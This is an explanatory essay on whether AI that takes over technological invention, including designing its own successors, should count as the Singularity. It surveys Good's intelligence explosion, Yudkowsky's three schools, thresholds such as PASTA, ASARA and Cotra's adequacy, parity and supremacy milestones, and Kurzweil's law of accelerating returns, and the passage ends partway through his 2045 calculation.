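# Does AI that invents new technologies by itself count as the Singularity?

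## Where the word comes from and what is in dispute

The Singularity, or technological singularity, is a hypothetical transition in which technology changes human life so deeply that the past is no longer a guide to the future. It is named after the singularities of mathematics and physics, and capitalized to distinguish it from them. Writers have used the word for quite different events. The online forum LessWrong lists meanings that range from a period of rapid change to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence.

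One candidate falls somewhere in between: the moment when artificial intelligence (AI) takes over the invention of new technologies, including its own successors. Automated invention here means that AI systems conceive, design and test new technologies without human researchers. Some people hold that this would be the Singularity. Others would call it a precursor, a development that comes before the Singularity and signals or causes it. The dispute is partly factual, since nobody knows how fast change would come once machines did the inventing. Much of it is also about the word "Singularity", which has been used in several senses.

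### Growth that reaches infinity

In mathematics a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving regularly, and growth supplies a simple example. Let x be some quantity, say the computing power in the world, and let dx/dt be the rate at which it grows. Suppose the rate equals the amount already there:

dx/dt = x

If x starts at 1, the solution is x = e^t, ordinary exponential growth. The quantity doubles at a fixed interval, about every 0.69 units of time. It becomes enormous, but it is finite at every date anyone could name, and no point on the curve differs in kind from any other. Now let the rate equal the square of the amount:

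dx/dt = x²

The solution is x = 1/(T − t), where the starting amount determines the constant T. If T is 10, then x is 0.1 at time 0, 1 at time 9, 10 at time 9.9 and 100 at time 9.99. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so x doubles infinitely many times before time 10. The singularity is at time T, where the formula divides by zero. Exponential growth, however fast, never produces a singularity.

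A famous forecast shows the limits of such an equation. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two of his students fitted a growth law to 24 estimates of world population over some 2,000 years. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, gives the rate as proportional to N^(1+k), where N is the population and the best-fitting k is about 1, so this is very nearly the squared law above. The fitted T, when the equation gives an infinite population, was 13 November 2026. Population cannot be infinite, so the equation had to fail before that date. By about 1993, according to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), population growth had begun to fall behind the curve, and the birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960.

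The same arithmetic appears in arguments about machines. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) describes one that he credits to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff and calls the "speed explosion". Suppose that doubling the speed of computers always takes two years of engineering work, and that human-level AI running on the newest computers does the work. The first doubling takes two years. The AI then runs twice as fast, so it finishes the next two years of work in one calendar year, the following two in six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, speed would pass every finite value within four years. Human engineers would still need two years for each doubling, so speed would grow only exponentially, because faster chips do not make their brains faster.

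Chalmers accepts that a literal infinity is physically impossible, but he thinks the process might still take speed and intelligence far beyond human capacity. He reserves the literal infinity for a "very strict" sense of "singularity" that his argument does not depend on.

A second comparison comes from physics. The known laws break down at the singularity in the centre of a black hole, and no signal from inside the surrounding event horizon reaches an outside observer. People who liken the Singularity to a black hole mean that nobody on this side of it can see what happens on the other side. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science fiction writer who popularized the word, drew on both mathematics and physics. In a talk, Vinge (2005) explained that a mathematical singularity is a place where some regularity is lost, though nothing has to become infinite there. He took from physics the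 idea of a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is harder to know.

### Von Neumann's remark

The word appeared long before Vinge, in a memorial article for the mathematician John von Neumann. In *John von Neumann*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in the way people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not go on.

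That sentence is the only evidence, and it is weaker than its fame suggests. Ulam is paraphrasing, and he does not make clear which of the two men introduced the word. "Essential singularity" is also a technical term for a point near which a function approaches no limit, finite or infinite. Both men were mathematicians and would have known this, but it is not known whether they meant the term so precisely.

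The remark is about technology in general and doesn't mention thinking machines, though von Neumann had thought about them. Ulam describes von Neumann's unfinished theory of automata and his interest in the workings of the nervous system. In the same article, the remark directly follows von Neumann's worry that humanity might one day lose its present curiosity about science. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, quotes the passage and adds that von Neumann appears to have had normal progress in mind, not the creation of a superhuman intellect. In this oldest sense of the word, it doesn't matter who does the inventing, so human engineers could bring about the Singularity by themselves if they worked fast enough.

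### Good's intelligence explosion

The British statistician Irving John Good brought machines into the story. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture for IBM, Good (1959) remarked that once a machine was good enough, people could set it to designing a better one. He said an "explosion" would follow, and people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines. In this account, AI designs better AI first, and automated invention in general follows as a result.

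Six years later he gave the argument the form that nearly everyone now quotes. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasons as follows:

1. Define an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. The design of machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
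4. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention that people need ever make.

Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. Many quotations of the last step of his argument leave out its proviso that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* prints the whole sentence.

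Good begins with a machine that already beats every human at everything, including machine design. A machine that only matched human designers falls outside his definition, and these four steps do not settle what would happen if one existed. Even for the superhuman machine, the third step relies on an unstated assumption. Chalmers, who rebuilt the argument premise by premise, found that it depends on an increase in intelligence bringing a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which he calls a proportionality thesis. He also shows how this might fail. A gain of 10 per cent in one generation might lead to only 5 per cent in the next, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Even if that series continued for ever, it would level off about 21 per cent above its starting point, so there would be no intelligence explosion even though every machine built a better one.

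So separate names for the loop and the explosion are useful. Recursive self-improvement is AI building better AI, which in turn builds better AI. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, reserve the term for systems that get better at improving themselves, since a system may get better at its tasks without doing so. An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in machine intelligence far beyond the human level. Its supposed result is superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Chalmers requires a superintelligence to be at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

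Authors who all start from Good use the word "singularity" for different parts of this sequence. Chalmers prefers to use it for the intelligence explosion itself. Zhang and colleagues use it for the end state, with recursive self-improvement as the mechanism and the explosion as the process. The philosopher David Thorstad, who argues against the singularity hypothesis, describes the singularity as a discontinuity in human history that results from the explosion, after which our fate depends largely on how we interact with artificial agents.

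### Yudkowsky's three schools

By 2007 the confusion already annoyed Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who believed in the intelligence explosion. In a short essay, he sorted the discussion into three schools and gave each a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim (Yudkowsky, 2007).

The school of accelerating change holds that technological change feeds on itself and therefore speeds up, so people underestimate the future when they expect about as much change as they have already lived through. Technology changes faster now than it did 500 years ago, and it changed faster then than it did 5,000 years ago. The school's best-known member is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, author of a "law of accelerating returns". In its strong form, the school holds that progress follows smooth, usually exponential curves, so one can predict fairly precisely when a technology such as AI will arrive.

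Members of the event horizon school, Vinge's school, point out that human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far. They argue that once technology improves on human intelligence, the future will differ in kind from anything before it. For Vinge, superhuman minds are the essence of the Singularity. The strong version of the claim is that the future then becomes absolutely unpredictable, just as you could not know where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would move unless you played as well as it did.

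Good, Yudkowsky and others in the intelligence explosion school emphasize that intelligence is the source of technology. They argue that if technology can produce minds smarter than the smartest humans, those minds can make still smarter ones. The strong claim is that this process resembles a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement setting off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size until superintelligence arrives.

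Yudkowsky observes that the core claims support each other, but the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, a forecast for the year 2099 might extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The event horizon school calls that period unpredictable, and the intelligence explosion school expects the pace of progress to jump when such AI arrives rather than stay steady.

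Automated invention fits awkwardly into this scheme. Change can accelerate while people do all the inventing, and the other two core claims both require minds better than human ones. No school is specifically about machines that take over invention but are only as good at it as people. Such machines could still count as the Singularity, but anyone who says so should explain what else changes when they arrive. Yudkowsky fairly asks the same of an old definition of the Singularity as the time when technological development is fastest: what makes that moment interesting, apart from the definition?

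### What it could mean for AI to invent

The phrase "AI invents" also covers several situations that people often treat as one. In the mildest case, AI helps people invent. It may do most of the work, but the work would stop without human researchers' contributions.

*Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), by the economist Tom Cunningham, lists terms that writers have coined for thresholds in AI capability. Two of them help to place AI that can invent technologies in general without humans. Holden Karnofsky's "PASTA" is AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up scientific and technological advance. Ajeya Cotra's "adequacy" is the point at which AI goes beyond assisting people and can first keep up some output in a field with no humans at all, even if with great difficulty.

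AI that invents better AI is a narrower idea than AI that invents technology in general, and either could happen without the other. Machines might discover drugs and alloys for decades while people went on designing the machines, or they might design their own successors inside a few companies while people invented everything else. Arguments about explosions concentrate on the design of better AI because only that directly increases the ability to invent. The term "recursive self-improvement" is also used loosely. Cunningham quotes Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, who separates a "maximalist" version, in which an AI system designs its successor autonomously, from a "prosaic" one, in which the AI companies' productivity compounds. In the prosaic version, people may still do indispensable work, with AI providing no more than very effective help.

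The disagreement is easier to locate in an imagined world where AI does all the inventing. Machines conceive, design and test every drug, engine and chip, and design their own successors, with no human researchers left. They work at the same pace and standard as human researchers did, so ten years of their research yields about as much as ten years of human research used to. A new generation may be cheaper to run or easier to repair, but it is no better at inventing than people were.

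Such a world may be impossible to sustain, and anyone who accepts the speed explosion will expect it to end almost as soon as it begins. It is useful because it separates one change, the disappearance of people from invention, from the superhuman minds and runaway growth that most forecasts include with it. The question for each account is whether this world has passed the Singularity as that account defines it.

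It is debatable whether von Neumann's remark applies to the test case. Technology there moves no faster than before, yet one could doubt that human affairs "as we know them" would continue in a world where no human discovers anything. Good's passage is harder to apply because the test case matches only part of it. People there have already made the last invention they need ever make, but there is no ultraintelligent machine and no intelligence explosion.

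## The view that automated invention is itself the Singularity

In the test case, machines do all the inventing, but there are no superhuman minds and no runaway growth. Any argument for calling the arrival of such a world the Singularity must therefore be based on who does the inventing. Few people have argued for this view at length, and the best case for it draws largely on writers who carefully describe machines taking over invention but call it something else.

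### The case for the view

People have invented every technology so far, even when machines helped them. In *Six Milestones for AI Automation*, an April 2026 essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra illustrates how unusual it would be for this to change. Cotra, an AI forecaster at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, asks how far output would fall if all the people were taken out of a sector of the economy. In every major sector it would fall by 100 per cent, as it would have at any time in the past. Farms have far more machinery than they had in the year 1000, but without people the combine harvesters would stand idle and everyone would still starve.

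The steam engine and the computer greatly increased what an inventor could do, but people still had to do the inventing. On this view, if even some invention could continue without people, that would be a change in kind, unlike any earlier gain in productivity. A machine that goes from slightly worse than the best human to slightly better has changed only in degree.

A second argument is that automated invention deserves the name because it would cause both superintelligence and a transformed society. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021), Karnofsky argues that the supply of human minds limits innovation, and that the human population grows only so fast. Today's computers contribute to innovation but cannot do everything needed to have new ideas and get themselves copied more efficiently. AI that could do all of this would remove the limit, because its ideas would lead to more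 AI systems, which would have more ideas. Karnofsky thinks this might or might not set off an intelligence explosion, but he argues that even without one, systems only as good as people at making more such systems could cause explosive progress. If he is right, automated invention could be enough for explosive progress, and superhuman minds are only one possible result.

Someone who accepts all that might still want separate names for automated invention and the upheaval it could cause, just as we distinguish a lit fuse from an explosion. A defender could answer that the Industrial Revolution takes its name from a change in how people made things, although most of what made it important, the wealth and the cities, came afterwards. That is a fair precedent for naming an upheaval after its source, but it applies only if automated invention does lead to an upheaval, which depends on whether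 the loop accelerates.

The last argument is that one can check whether automated invention has happened, while people can disagree about whether a given decade transformed human life and no measurement will settle the matter. Harsh Shivam, a journalist at the Indian newspaper Business Standard, makes this point about recursive self-improvement in *AI singularity explained*. He calls it a threshold that one can in principle check, because a system either is improving its own successor without human direction or isn't.

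The check would be awkward in practice. Cotra points out that when AI could first barely run a field alone, nobody would have a reason to let it, since people and AI together would do far better. In April 2026 she thought that a company's AI agents, left to do all its AI research, would probably get stuck within weeks, though she wrote that she wouldn't be "totally shocked" to learn that they could already make some progress. The decisive experiment would be to send all the researchers home, which no company is likely to try. Still, that is a definite experiment, and it is hard to think of one that would test whether "human life is transformed".

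### Who holds it

The plainest statement of the view comes from an ABC News report, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (Zahn, 2026), which describes a threshold at which the technology can improve itself, a milestone known as the singularity. This definition equates the Singularity with self-improvement, which is narrower than invention in general. Shivam attributes a similar idea to Good, in which a machine becomes skilled enough at designing machines to build a better version of itself, and the loop then runs faster than humans can follow. This attribution makes the idea look older than it is, because Good's argument started from a machine that was already superhuman.

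Some authors come close to this view without equating automated invention with the Singularity. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (Erden, 2025) describes the Singularity as a period of greatly accelerated technological advance that changes the human condition within a lifetime. AI that drives science and technology autonomously is the most prominent link between AI and that period, but it is a cause of the acceleration rather than the Singularity itself. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015), also treats self-improvement as a route to the Singularity, as its title shows, and places the intelligence explosion at the Singularity itself. In a 2026 comment that Shivam reports, Yampolskiy said, "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity."

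Cunningham also quotes Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who use the phrase "software-only singularity". They imagine AI that automates research on its own software while running on a fixed stock of computers. Better algorithms let the same computers run more AI researchers, which find still better algorithms. Erdil and Barnett write that automating the research means such a singularity "might become possible", so even they treat the singularity as a possible result of automation.

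The people who have defined the takeover most carefully mostly avoid the word "Singularity". It does not appear in Karnofsky's essay, in Cotra's, or in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. The omission proves little, since they may want a term with less history. Karnofsky says he coined his own term partly to escape the baggage of "artificial general intelligence".

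Clark uses the word "singularity" more freely in his newsletter. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) put the heading "The coding singularity" over a discussion of AI that writes software. In a later issue, *Import AI 480*, he described an AI company's proof of a conjecture in quantum theory as "an evocative taste of the singularity". Neither phrase is a definition. He doesn't use the word in his most serious remark on the subject, where he says he expects fully automated AI research to take the world across a "Rubicon" into a future that is almost impossible to forecast. This is very close to Vinge's idea of the Singularity, though Vinge tied the unpredictability to superhuman minds.

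### What exactly AI would have to do

Karnofsky's PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement) is the broadest of the proposed thresholds. Karnofsky imagines that it could be a group of AIs, with some writing papers, others criticizing designs or judging whether an idea is original, and "manager" AIs dividing up the work. Together they could do everything in research that used to need a human, even if none of them had general intelligence.

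ASARA (AI Systems for AI R&D Automation) covers only research on AI. Cunningham quotes two quite different definitions. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) describe systems that could substitute for any remote research worker at the companies advancing the state of the art in AI. Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025) describe AI that can replace every human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking at 30 times human speed. That is 900 times as much thinking for each researcher replaced. The second definition makes it much easier to argue that ASARA would cause an explosion, because it already includes an enormous increase in research effort.

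Favaro and Clark set the threshold at recursive self-improvement, by which they mean an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. This is the "maximalist" version of the idea. In *Import AI 460*, Clark (2026) thinks the "prosaic" version, in which AI companies' productivity compounds, has already started at Anthropic. The prosaic version isn't automated invention, however fast it goes, as long as the researchers remain indispensable.

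| Threshold | What AI must be able to do | Field | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASTA (Karnofsky) | All the human activities needed to speed up science and technology | Invention in general | No figure |
| ASARA, first definition | Substitute for any remote research worker at leading AI companies | AI only | No figure |
| ASARA, second definition | Replace each researcher with 30 equally capable systems | AI only | 30 times human speed |
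| "Maximalist" self-improvement (Favaro and Clark) | Design and develop its own successor autonomously | AI only | No figure |
| "Prosaic" self-improvement (Clark) | Make AI companies more productive, with people still involved | AI only | Gains that compound |

PASTA is therefore the only one that matches the view as it stands. The others require a further step to reach invention in general. Favaro and Clark expect that AI able to automate AI research would have skills that carry over to the rest of science. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, separate the stages, with headings for progress in AI capabilities, a "technology explosion" and an "industrial explosion".

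The skills might not carry over automatically. Clark argued in May 2026 that AI might automate its own development without being able to invent radically new ideas. Such ideas are rare; one example is the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models. Between them, he says, the field advances mostly by enlarging a system that works, seeing what breaks and fixing it. A machine that excelled at this routine could build its successor, which would pass the maximalist threshold, but still be too poor at inventing things like engines or vaccines to qualify as PASTA.

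Nearly all these definitions also concern what AI *can* do, whereas this view requires AI to have actually taken over invention. A company might own a system capable of building its successor but keep employing a thousand researchers, out of caution or because the law required it. On the view as stated, the Singularity would not happen while those researchers still worked there.

### One view, three dates

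Even once the field is settled, "AI takes over invention" could refer to several moments. Cotra separates three of them, and her test of removing people gives each a fairly exact meaning. Adequacy is the first time that removing the people would not stop progress entirely. Parity is the first time that removing the AI would slow progress more than removing the people would. Supremacy is the first time that output would rise if the people left.

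Take an invented sector and set its output with people and AI together at 100 in every year.

| | Output without people | Output without AI | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 2 | 80 | Adequacy |
| Year 3 | 50 | 40 | Parity |
| Year 5 | 101 | – | Supremacy |

In year 1 the AI can barely keep going alone. Removing the people would reduce output by 98 of the 100 units, while removing the AI would reduce it by only 20. (The losses add up to more than 100 because people and AI make each other more productive.) By year 3 the AI matters more, since removing it would reduce output by 60 units and removing the people would reduce it by 50. People may still be much better than AI at some parts of the work, though. In year 5 they hinder it. Cotra compares this stage to chess, where a human with a computer can draw against another computer, but only by accepting every move the computer suggests.

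So the same view gives three dates for the Singularity. The argument from a change of kind supports year 1, when the loss first drops below 100 per cent. But AI could produce just 2 units without people that year, so it would be odd to say it had taken over invention. "Taken over" fits year 5 much better, because by then the machines do better alone than with human help. But that makes them superhuman at invention in the ordinary sense, and the view was supposed to do without that standard.

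Cotra once used a fourth threshold, defining the full automation of AI research as the point where the leading company could dismiss its entire technical staff and lose less than 25 per cent of its rate of progress. In the invented sector, this point falls somewhere between years 3 and 5. She calls the 25 per cent figure "pretty arbitrary".

How much this matters depends on how far apart the dates are. In April 2026 Cotra guessed that AI research would reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later and supremacy within one more. If she is right, the choice moves the Singularity by about three years, a smaller gap than those historians argue over when they date the Industrial Revolution. But if progress stalled after adequacy, the two sides' dates might be decades apart.

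### Tools, laboratories and goals

Engineers have long used tools to design better tools, and a sceptic may doubt that AI is doing anything different. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note that AI's part in technological development has precedents in simulation, automated optimization, theorem proving and computer-aided design. If AI belongs on that list, there may never be a point at which it changes from a tool into an inventor.

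Yampolskiy's distinction between indirect and direct improvement is a useful reply. When human scientists use better software to build better AI, he calls the improvement indirect because the scientists themselves don't change. In direct self-improvement, the system is responsible for all the changes. Cotra's test separates the two cases. If the chip designers all go home and their software stops, no new chip appears, however capable the software is. The history of tools gives good reason to expect that automated invention will arrive gradually, but it doesn't show that it will never arrive.

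A gradual approach causes a different problem, which Karnofsky raises against his own argument in *Weak point in "most important century"*. He asks what would follow if AI could automate only 99 per cent of what scientific and technological advance needs. Suppose the last 1 per cent takes people as long as it does now, and nothing else can proceed until they finish. Then the whole process can go at most 100 times faster, however fast the machines are. This is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest part limits the whole. Even research that went ten times faster than now would change the world enormously, but people would still be indispensable, so on this view the Singularity would not have happened. Machines that did all the research at the old human pace would pass the threshold, yet they would change the world much less.

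This weakens the case more than the point about tools does. The great consequences predicted in the argument from cause and effect depend on how much of the work of invention AI does and how fast it goes. The departure of the last human researcher, which completes the takeover, may add very little to them. A defender can still argue that the event is a change of kind, but then has to give up much of what made it seem so important.

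Physical testing is another obstacle, because finding out whether an invention works takes time and materials. Clark expects delays wherever fast digital work meets slow physical processes, as in drug trials. Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, discuss the same problem for AI products such as self-driving cars. Developers have to wait for the cars to fail under real conditions before they can learn from the failures, and people may not want to be test subjects in the meantime.

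These limits affect how fast invention happens, but the view is about who does the work. If AI designed a ten-year drug trial, ran it and interpreted the results, the drug would still be an automated invention, because the volunteers who took it would not be researchers. Machines can also do laboratory work. Carnegie Mellon University describes automated instruments that carry out large numbers of experiments by themselves and have been critical in genome sequencing and drug screening. Human scientists have usually chosen which experiments to run, and AI can now make that choice too.

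Somebody still has to repair the instruments and build the prototypes, and it is uncertain how soon machines could do such work without people. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, disagree about whether AI could do something even harder, which is to keep itself going and growing if every human died. Cotra thinks this ability is nearly imminent, while Lee believes it may never arrive. They discuss the shortcomings of humanoid robots and the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people cannot easily write down.

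Automated invention doesn't require that much independence, since people could mine the ore and run the power stations while machines did the research. It's harder to say whether invention is automated if a technician builds prototypes from a machine's drawings. PASTA covers all the human activities needed for faster progress, which probably include her work, so AI wouldn't qualify until a robot could do her job. The first definition of ASARA mentions only *remote* workers, who can do their jobs through a computer, so AI could meet it while people still did physical work such as plugging in cables.

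In comments that Shivam collects, the economist Ajay Agrawal says that AI systems "do not want anything" and that any purpose they display comes from the humans who set their objectives. Brian Jackson, a technology analyst, thinks a genuine singularity would involve AI setting its own goals and being able to sustain itself. If they are right, AI that invents what humans ask for is still a tool, no matter how little help it needs.

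Requiring AI to decide for itself what to invent seems too strict. A hospital that asks for a better painkiller does not become its inventor. People could keep deciding what they want from technology after machines had taken over all the work of supplying it. A system that built a better version of itself at a person's request would still have designed its successor autonomously.

Some goals, however, belong to the work of invention. Favaro and Clark describe how a new employee at Anthropic might be told to fix a broken button, a more experienced one to find out why a network slows down, and a senior one to decide what the team should build next. Much of a good researcher's work is deciding which problems are worth solving and when an approach is a dead end. In one Anthropic project, AI agents investigated whether a weaker AI model could reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents designed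 every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so under this view the project was not yet automated invention.

In one of Favaro and Clark's forecast scenarios, AI does most of the work of AI development, but this falls short of the threshold because humans still set research directions and judge the results. In another, AI systems build their own successors and people move mostly to oversight, validation and verification. Even this case is borderline. Inspectors who check whether a new system is safe to release are not inventing it, but if their findings determine what the machines try next, human researchers are still part of the process.

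### The test case

This view requires only that no human researchers are left, so the test case counts as the Singularity even though research goes no faster than before.

The machines meet most of the more exact thresholds. They do everything that human researchers did, so they meet the first definition of ASARA and design their own successors, as Favaro and Clark require. They also seem to meet Karnofsky's definition of PASTA, although he would expect them to speed up research, if only because people could make many copies of them. They do not meet the second definition of ASARA, since they think no faster than people. They have passed adequacy and parity, but not necessarily supremacy, because a human researcher who came out of retirement would be as good as the machines and might add a little to their output. A defender who wants the test case to count should therefore not choose supremacy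 as the threshold.

Defenders of this view must also accept that the Singularity might be hard to notice. Favaro and Clark say that reaching their own, narrower threshold would not by itself suggest an immediate change in how industry, societies or markets work. In the test case, even laboratories would work no faster than before. Former researchers would know that human research had ended, but a patient waiting for a new drug would wait just as long as before and might learn only from the news that no human had worked on it.

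## Kurzweil's account: a period of merger between people and machines

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) predicts a Singularity, which he defines as a "future period" in which technology changes so fast, and affects people so deeply, that it transforms human life irreversibly. Afterwards there would be no distinction between human and machine. This Singularity would be impossible to overlook, unlike the arrival of the test case. Machines that invent are part of his account, but he does not define the Singularity by them.

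### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil bases his forecasts on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. An evolutionary process uses the products of one stage to make the next, so each stage tends to arrive sooner than the last. For example, engineers designed the first computers on paper, but by 2005 they were designing new ones on existing computers, which worked out many of the details. He also applies the law to biology and regards technology as the continuation of biological evolution.

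Any one technology eventually runs out of room to improve. Engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could shrink them no further, but by then transistors were already selling in portable radios and could replace them. Kurzweil draws the progress of each technology as an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then flat. The overall trend stays exponential, he argues, because a new curve begins as the old one levels off. He favoured carbon nanotube circuits as the successor to the flat silicon chip, with quantum computing among several other candidates.

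Kurzweil goes further for information technologies, claiming that the rate of growth itself grows. Cheaper computing attracts more money, which pays for more research. By his figures, the computing power that a fixed sum could buy doubled every three years at the start of the twentieth century, every two years in the middle, and about every year by 2005. He calls this double exponential growth.

The law also gives him a history of the universe in six epochs, each of which stores information in a new way.

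| Epoch | Where the information is |
|---|---|
| 1. Physics and chemistry | The structure of atoms |
| 2. Biology | DNA |
| 3. Brains | Patterns of neurons |
| 4. Technology | Designs for hardware and software |
| 5. Merger of technology and human intelligence | Technology that has absorbed the methods of biology, including human intelligence |
| 6. The universe wakes up | Matter and energy everywhere, reorganized for computation |

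The Singularity begins with the fifth epoch, and in the sixth it spreads from Earth to the rest of the universe.

### Growth that stays finite

Kurzweil's Singularity is not a singularity in the mathematical sense. He says growth rates will remain finite, but will become so extreme that they appear to tear the fabric of history, though only to people who have not enhanced their brains. Even double exponential growth has a finite value at every date. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he calls the word "singularity" a metaphor for our inability to comprehend such a radical change with our present intelligence.

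An exponential curve never becomes infinite, and it has no other point that clearly marks the Singularity. Kurzweil often refers to the "knee of the curve", the stage at which exponential growth becomes noticeable. He illustrates it with a lake whose owner goes on holiday while lily pads cover less than 1 per cent of the water. The pads double every few days, and seven doublings multiply them by 128, so the owner returns to find the lake covered and the fish dead.

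The knee depends on how the graph is drawn, though the owner's surprise is real. Stretching or squeezing the vertical axis moves the knee to a different date. Kurzweil's own books also place it at different dates. In 2005 he thought that technology was just beginning to reach the knee, and in 2024 he wrote that the sharply steepening part of the curve had begun in the early 2020s.

### How people and machines would merge

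In the 2005 version, the merger depends on nanobots, robots about the size of a blood cell. Billions of them would travel through the brain's capillaries and communicate with its neurons. The biological part of a person's intelligence has a more or less fixed capacity, while the machine part would at least double in power every year, so the machine part would soon do most of the thinking. By 2024, Kurzweil was describing the merger as layers of virtual neurons "in the cloud" connected to the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles abstract thought.

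Kurzweil insists that the result would still be a human civilization. He writes that future machines will be human even if they are not biological, because they will descend from human designs and continue human culture. He also thinks that people, despite their limited thinking, can think abstractly well enough to say something useful about life after the Singularity, which Vinge doubted.

Jefferson Public Radio (2025), reporting on an interview with Kurzweil, observes that human-level AI by 2029 no longer seems far-fetched, and that he regards the merger between people and machines as the unusual part of his forecast. In remarks that the blogger pinouchon (2016) collected in *Yudkowsky disagreement with Kurzweil*, Yudkowsky says that merging is unlikely to produce the first superhuman intelligences. He compares it to putting a robotic exoskeleton on a horse, which was first attempted a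 century after the first cars and would still leave the horse slower than a car.

The two men agree more than the comparison suggests, since Kurzweil also expects machines to reach the human level on their own first. He adds that people will then catch up by merging with them. The example of the horse and the car is a good reason to doubt that people will catch up this way. If machines improve faster alone than when attached to a brain, people who merge with them could still fall behind.

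### Where machine invention comes in

Chapter 1 of the 2005 book lists 37 principles that the Singularity "involves". They cover brain scanning, virtual reality, pollution, emotional intelligence and the eventual saturation of the universe with thought. Only about four concern machines that design machines.

Those four contain most of the argument for recursive self-improvement. Once machines can engineer technology as people do, but much faster, they will be able to access and change their own designs. They will then improve themselves in a cycle that no unaided human can follow, with each round taking less time than the one before.

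Kurzweil uses this cycle to answer critics who told him that technological change could not go on accelerating because it would become too fast for humans to keep up with. He replies that machines will take over the thinking, so the trend can continue. Good expected machines that design machines to set off an explosion, whereas Kurzweil expects them to continue an existing trend after people have become too slow to sustain it. Someone looking only at his graph therefore could not tell when machines took over from human inventors.

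The subject comes up again in an imaginary conversation at the end of the chapter. Molly, a woman living in 2004, wants time to prepare for the Singularity and asks how she will know it is arriving. "Ray" tells her that she will have a million e-mails in her in-box. She replies that in that case it must be nearly here, and he never gives her a serious answer.

"Charles Darwin" then raises a possibility much closer to a harbinger, that a machine more intelligent than people should be able to design its own next generation. Molly points out that people already use machines to design machines. Darwin replies that human designers still guide them, and that once machines work at human level, "it kind of closes the loop". Ned Ludd, the legendary machine-breaker, adds that humans would then be out of the loop. Molly expects the process to be slow, but Ray disagrees, because a mind built like a human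 brain from the circuits of 2004 would think at least a million times faster than a person.

Kurzweil has Darwin describe automated invention as a new line of evolution, but he doesn't call it the Singularity. In the questions and answers that accompany *The Singularity Is Near*, he says that machines will first match human intelligence and then pass it, and that people will merge with their technology. Asked whether that is the Singularity, he answers, "No, that's just the precursor." Machines will then redesign themselves faster and faster until technical progress becomes too fast for unenhanced people to follow, which he says "will mark the Singularity".

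### Why human-level AI is not enough

Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people, and the machine passes if the judges cannot tell which one is the machine. He puts the Singularity in 2045, about sixteen years later. That delay needs explaining if a human-level machine can improve itself, because its improvements might be expected to bring the Singularity sooner.

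Kurzweil imagines asking a hundred people from a shopping mall to improve human intelligence. Even with the design of the brain in front of them, they would not get far, and they would probably struggle to build a simple computer. Thinking faster would not immediately solve the problem. A hundred scientists and engineers with the right training would do better. A machine equal to a hundred, then a thousand, then a million such people, all working faster than humans, would eventually bring a rapid acceleration.

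Kurzweil says that passing the Turing test only puts a machine at the level of an average educated person, who is more like the shoppers than the engineers. Machines will need time to master the necessary skills and knowledge. He therefore expects an "era of consolidation" after 2029, in which machine intelligence grows quickly but has not yet reached runaway growth.

This argument is sensible. It separates the ability to hold a conversation from the ability to do research, which the term "human-level AI" tends to blur, and it explains the interval between machines gaining the first and gaining the second. But automated invention starts only when machines can do what the engineers do, and the example of the shoppers doesn't show how long the Singularity would take to arrive after that.

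### How he reaches 2045

The date comes from a separate calculation, about hardware. He estimates that 10^16 calculations per second are enough to reproduce the functions of a human brain. Ten billion people would then have a combined capacity of 10^26. He assumes that in the early 2030s $1,000 will buy 10^17 calculations per second, and that the world will spend about $1 trillion a year on computing, or a billion times as much:

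10^9 × 10^17 = 10^26

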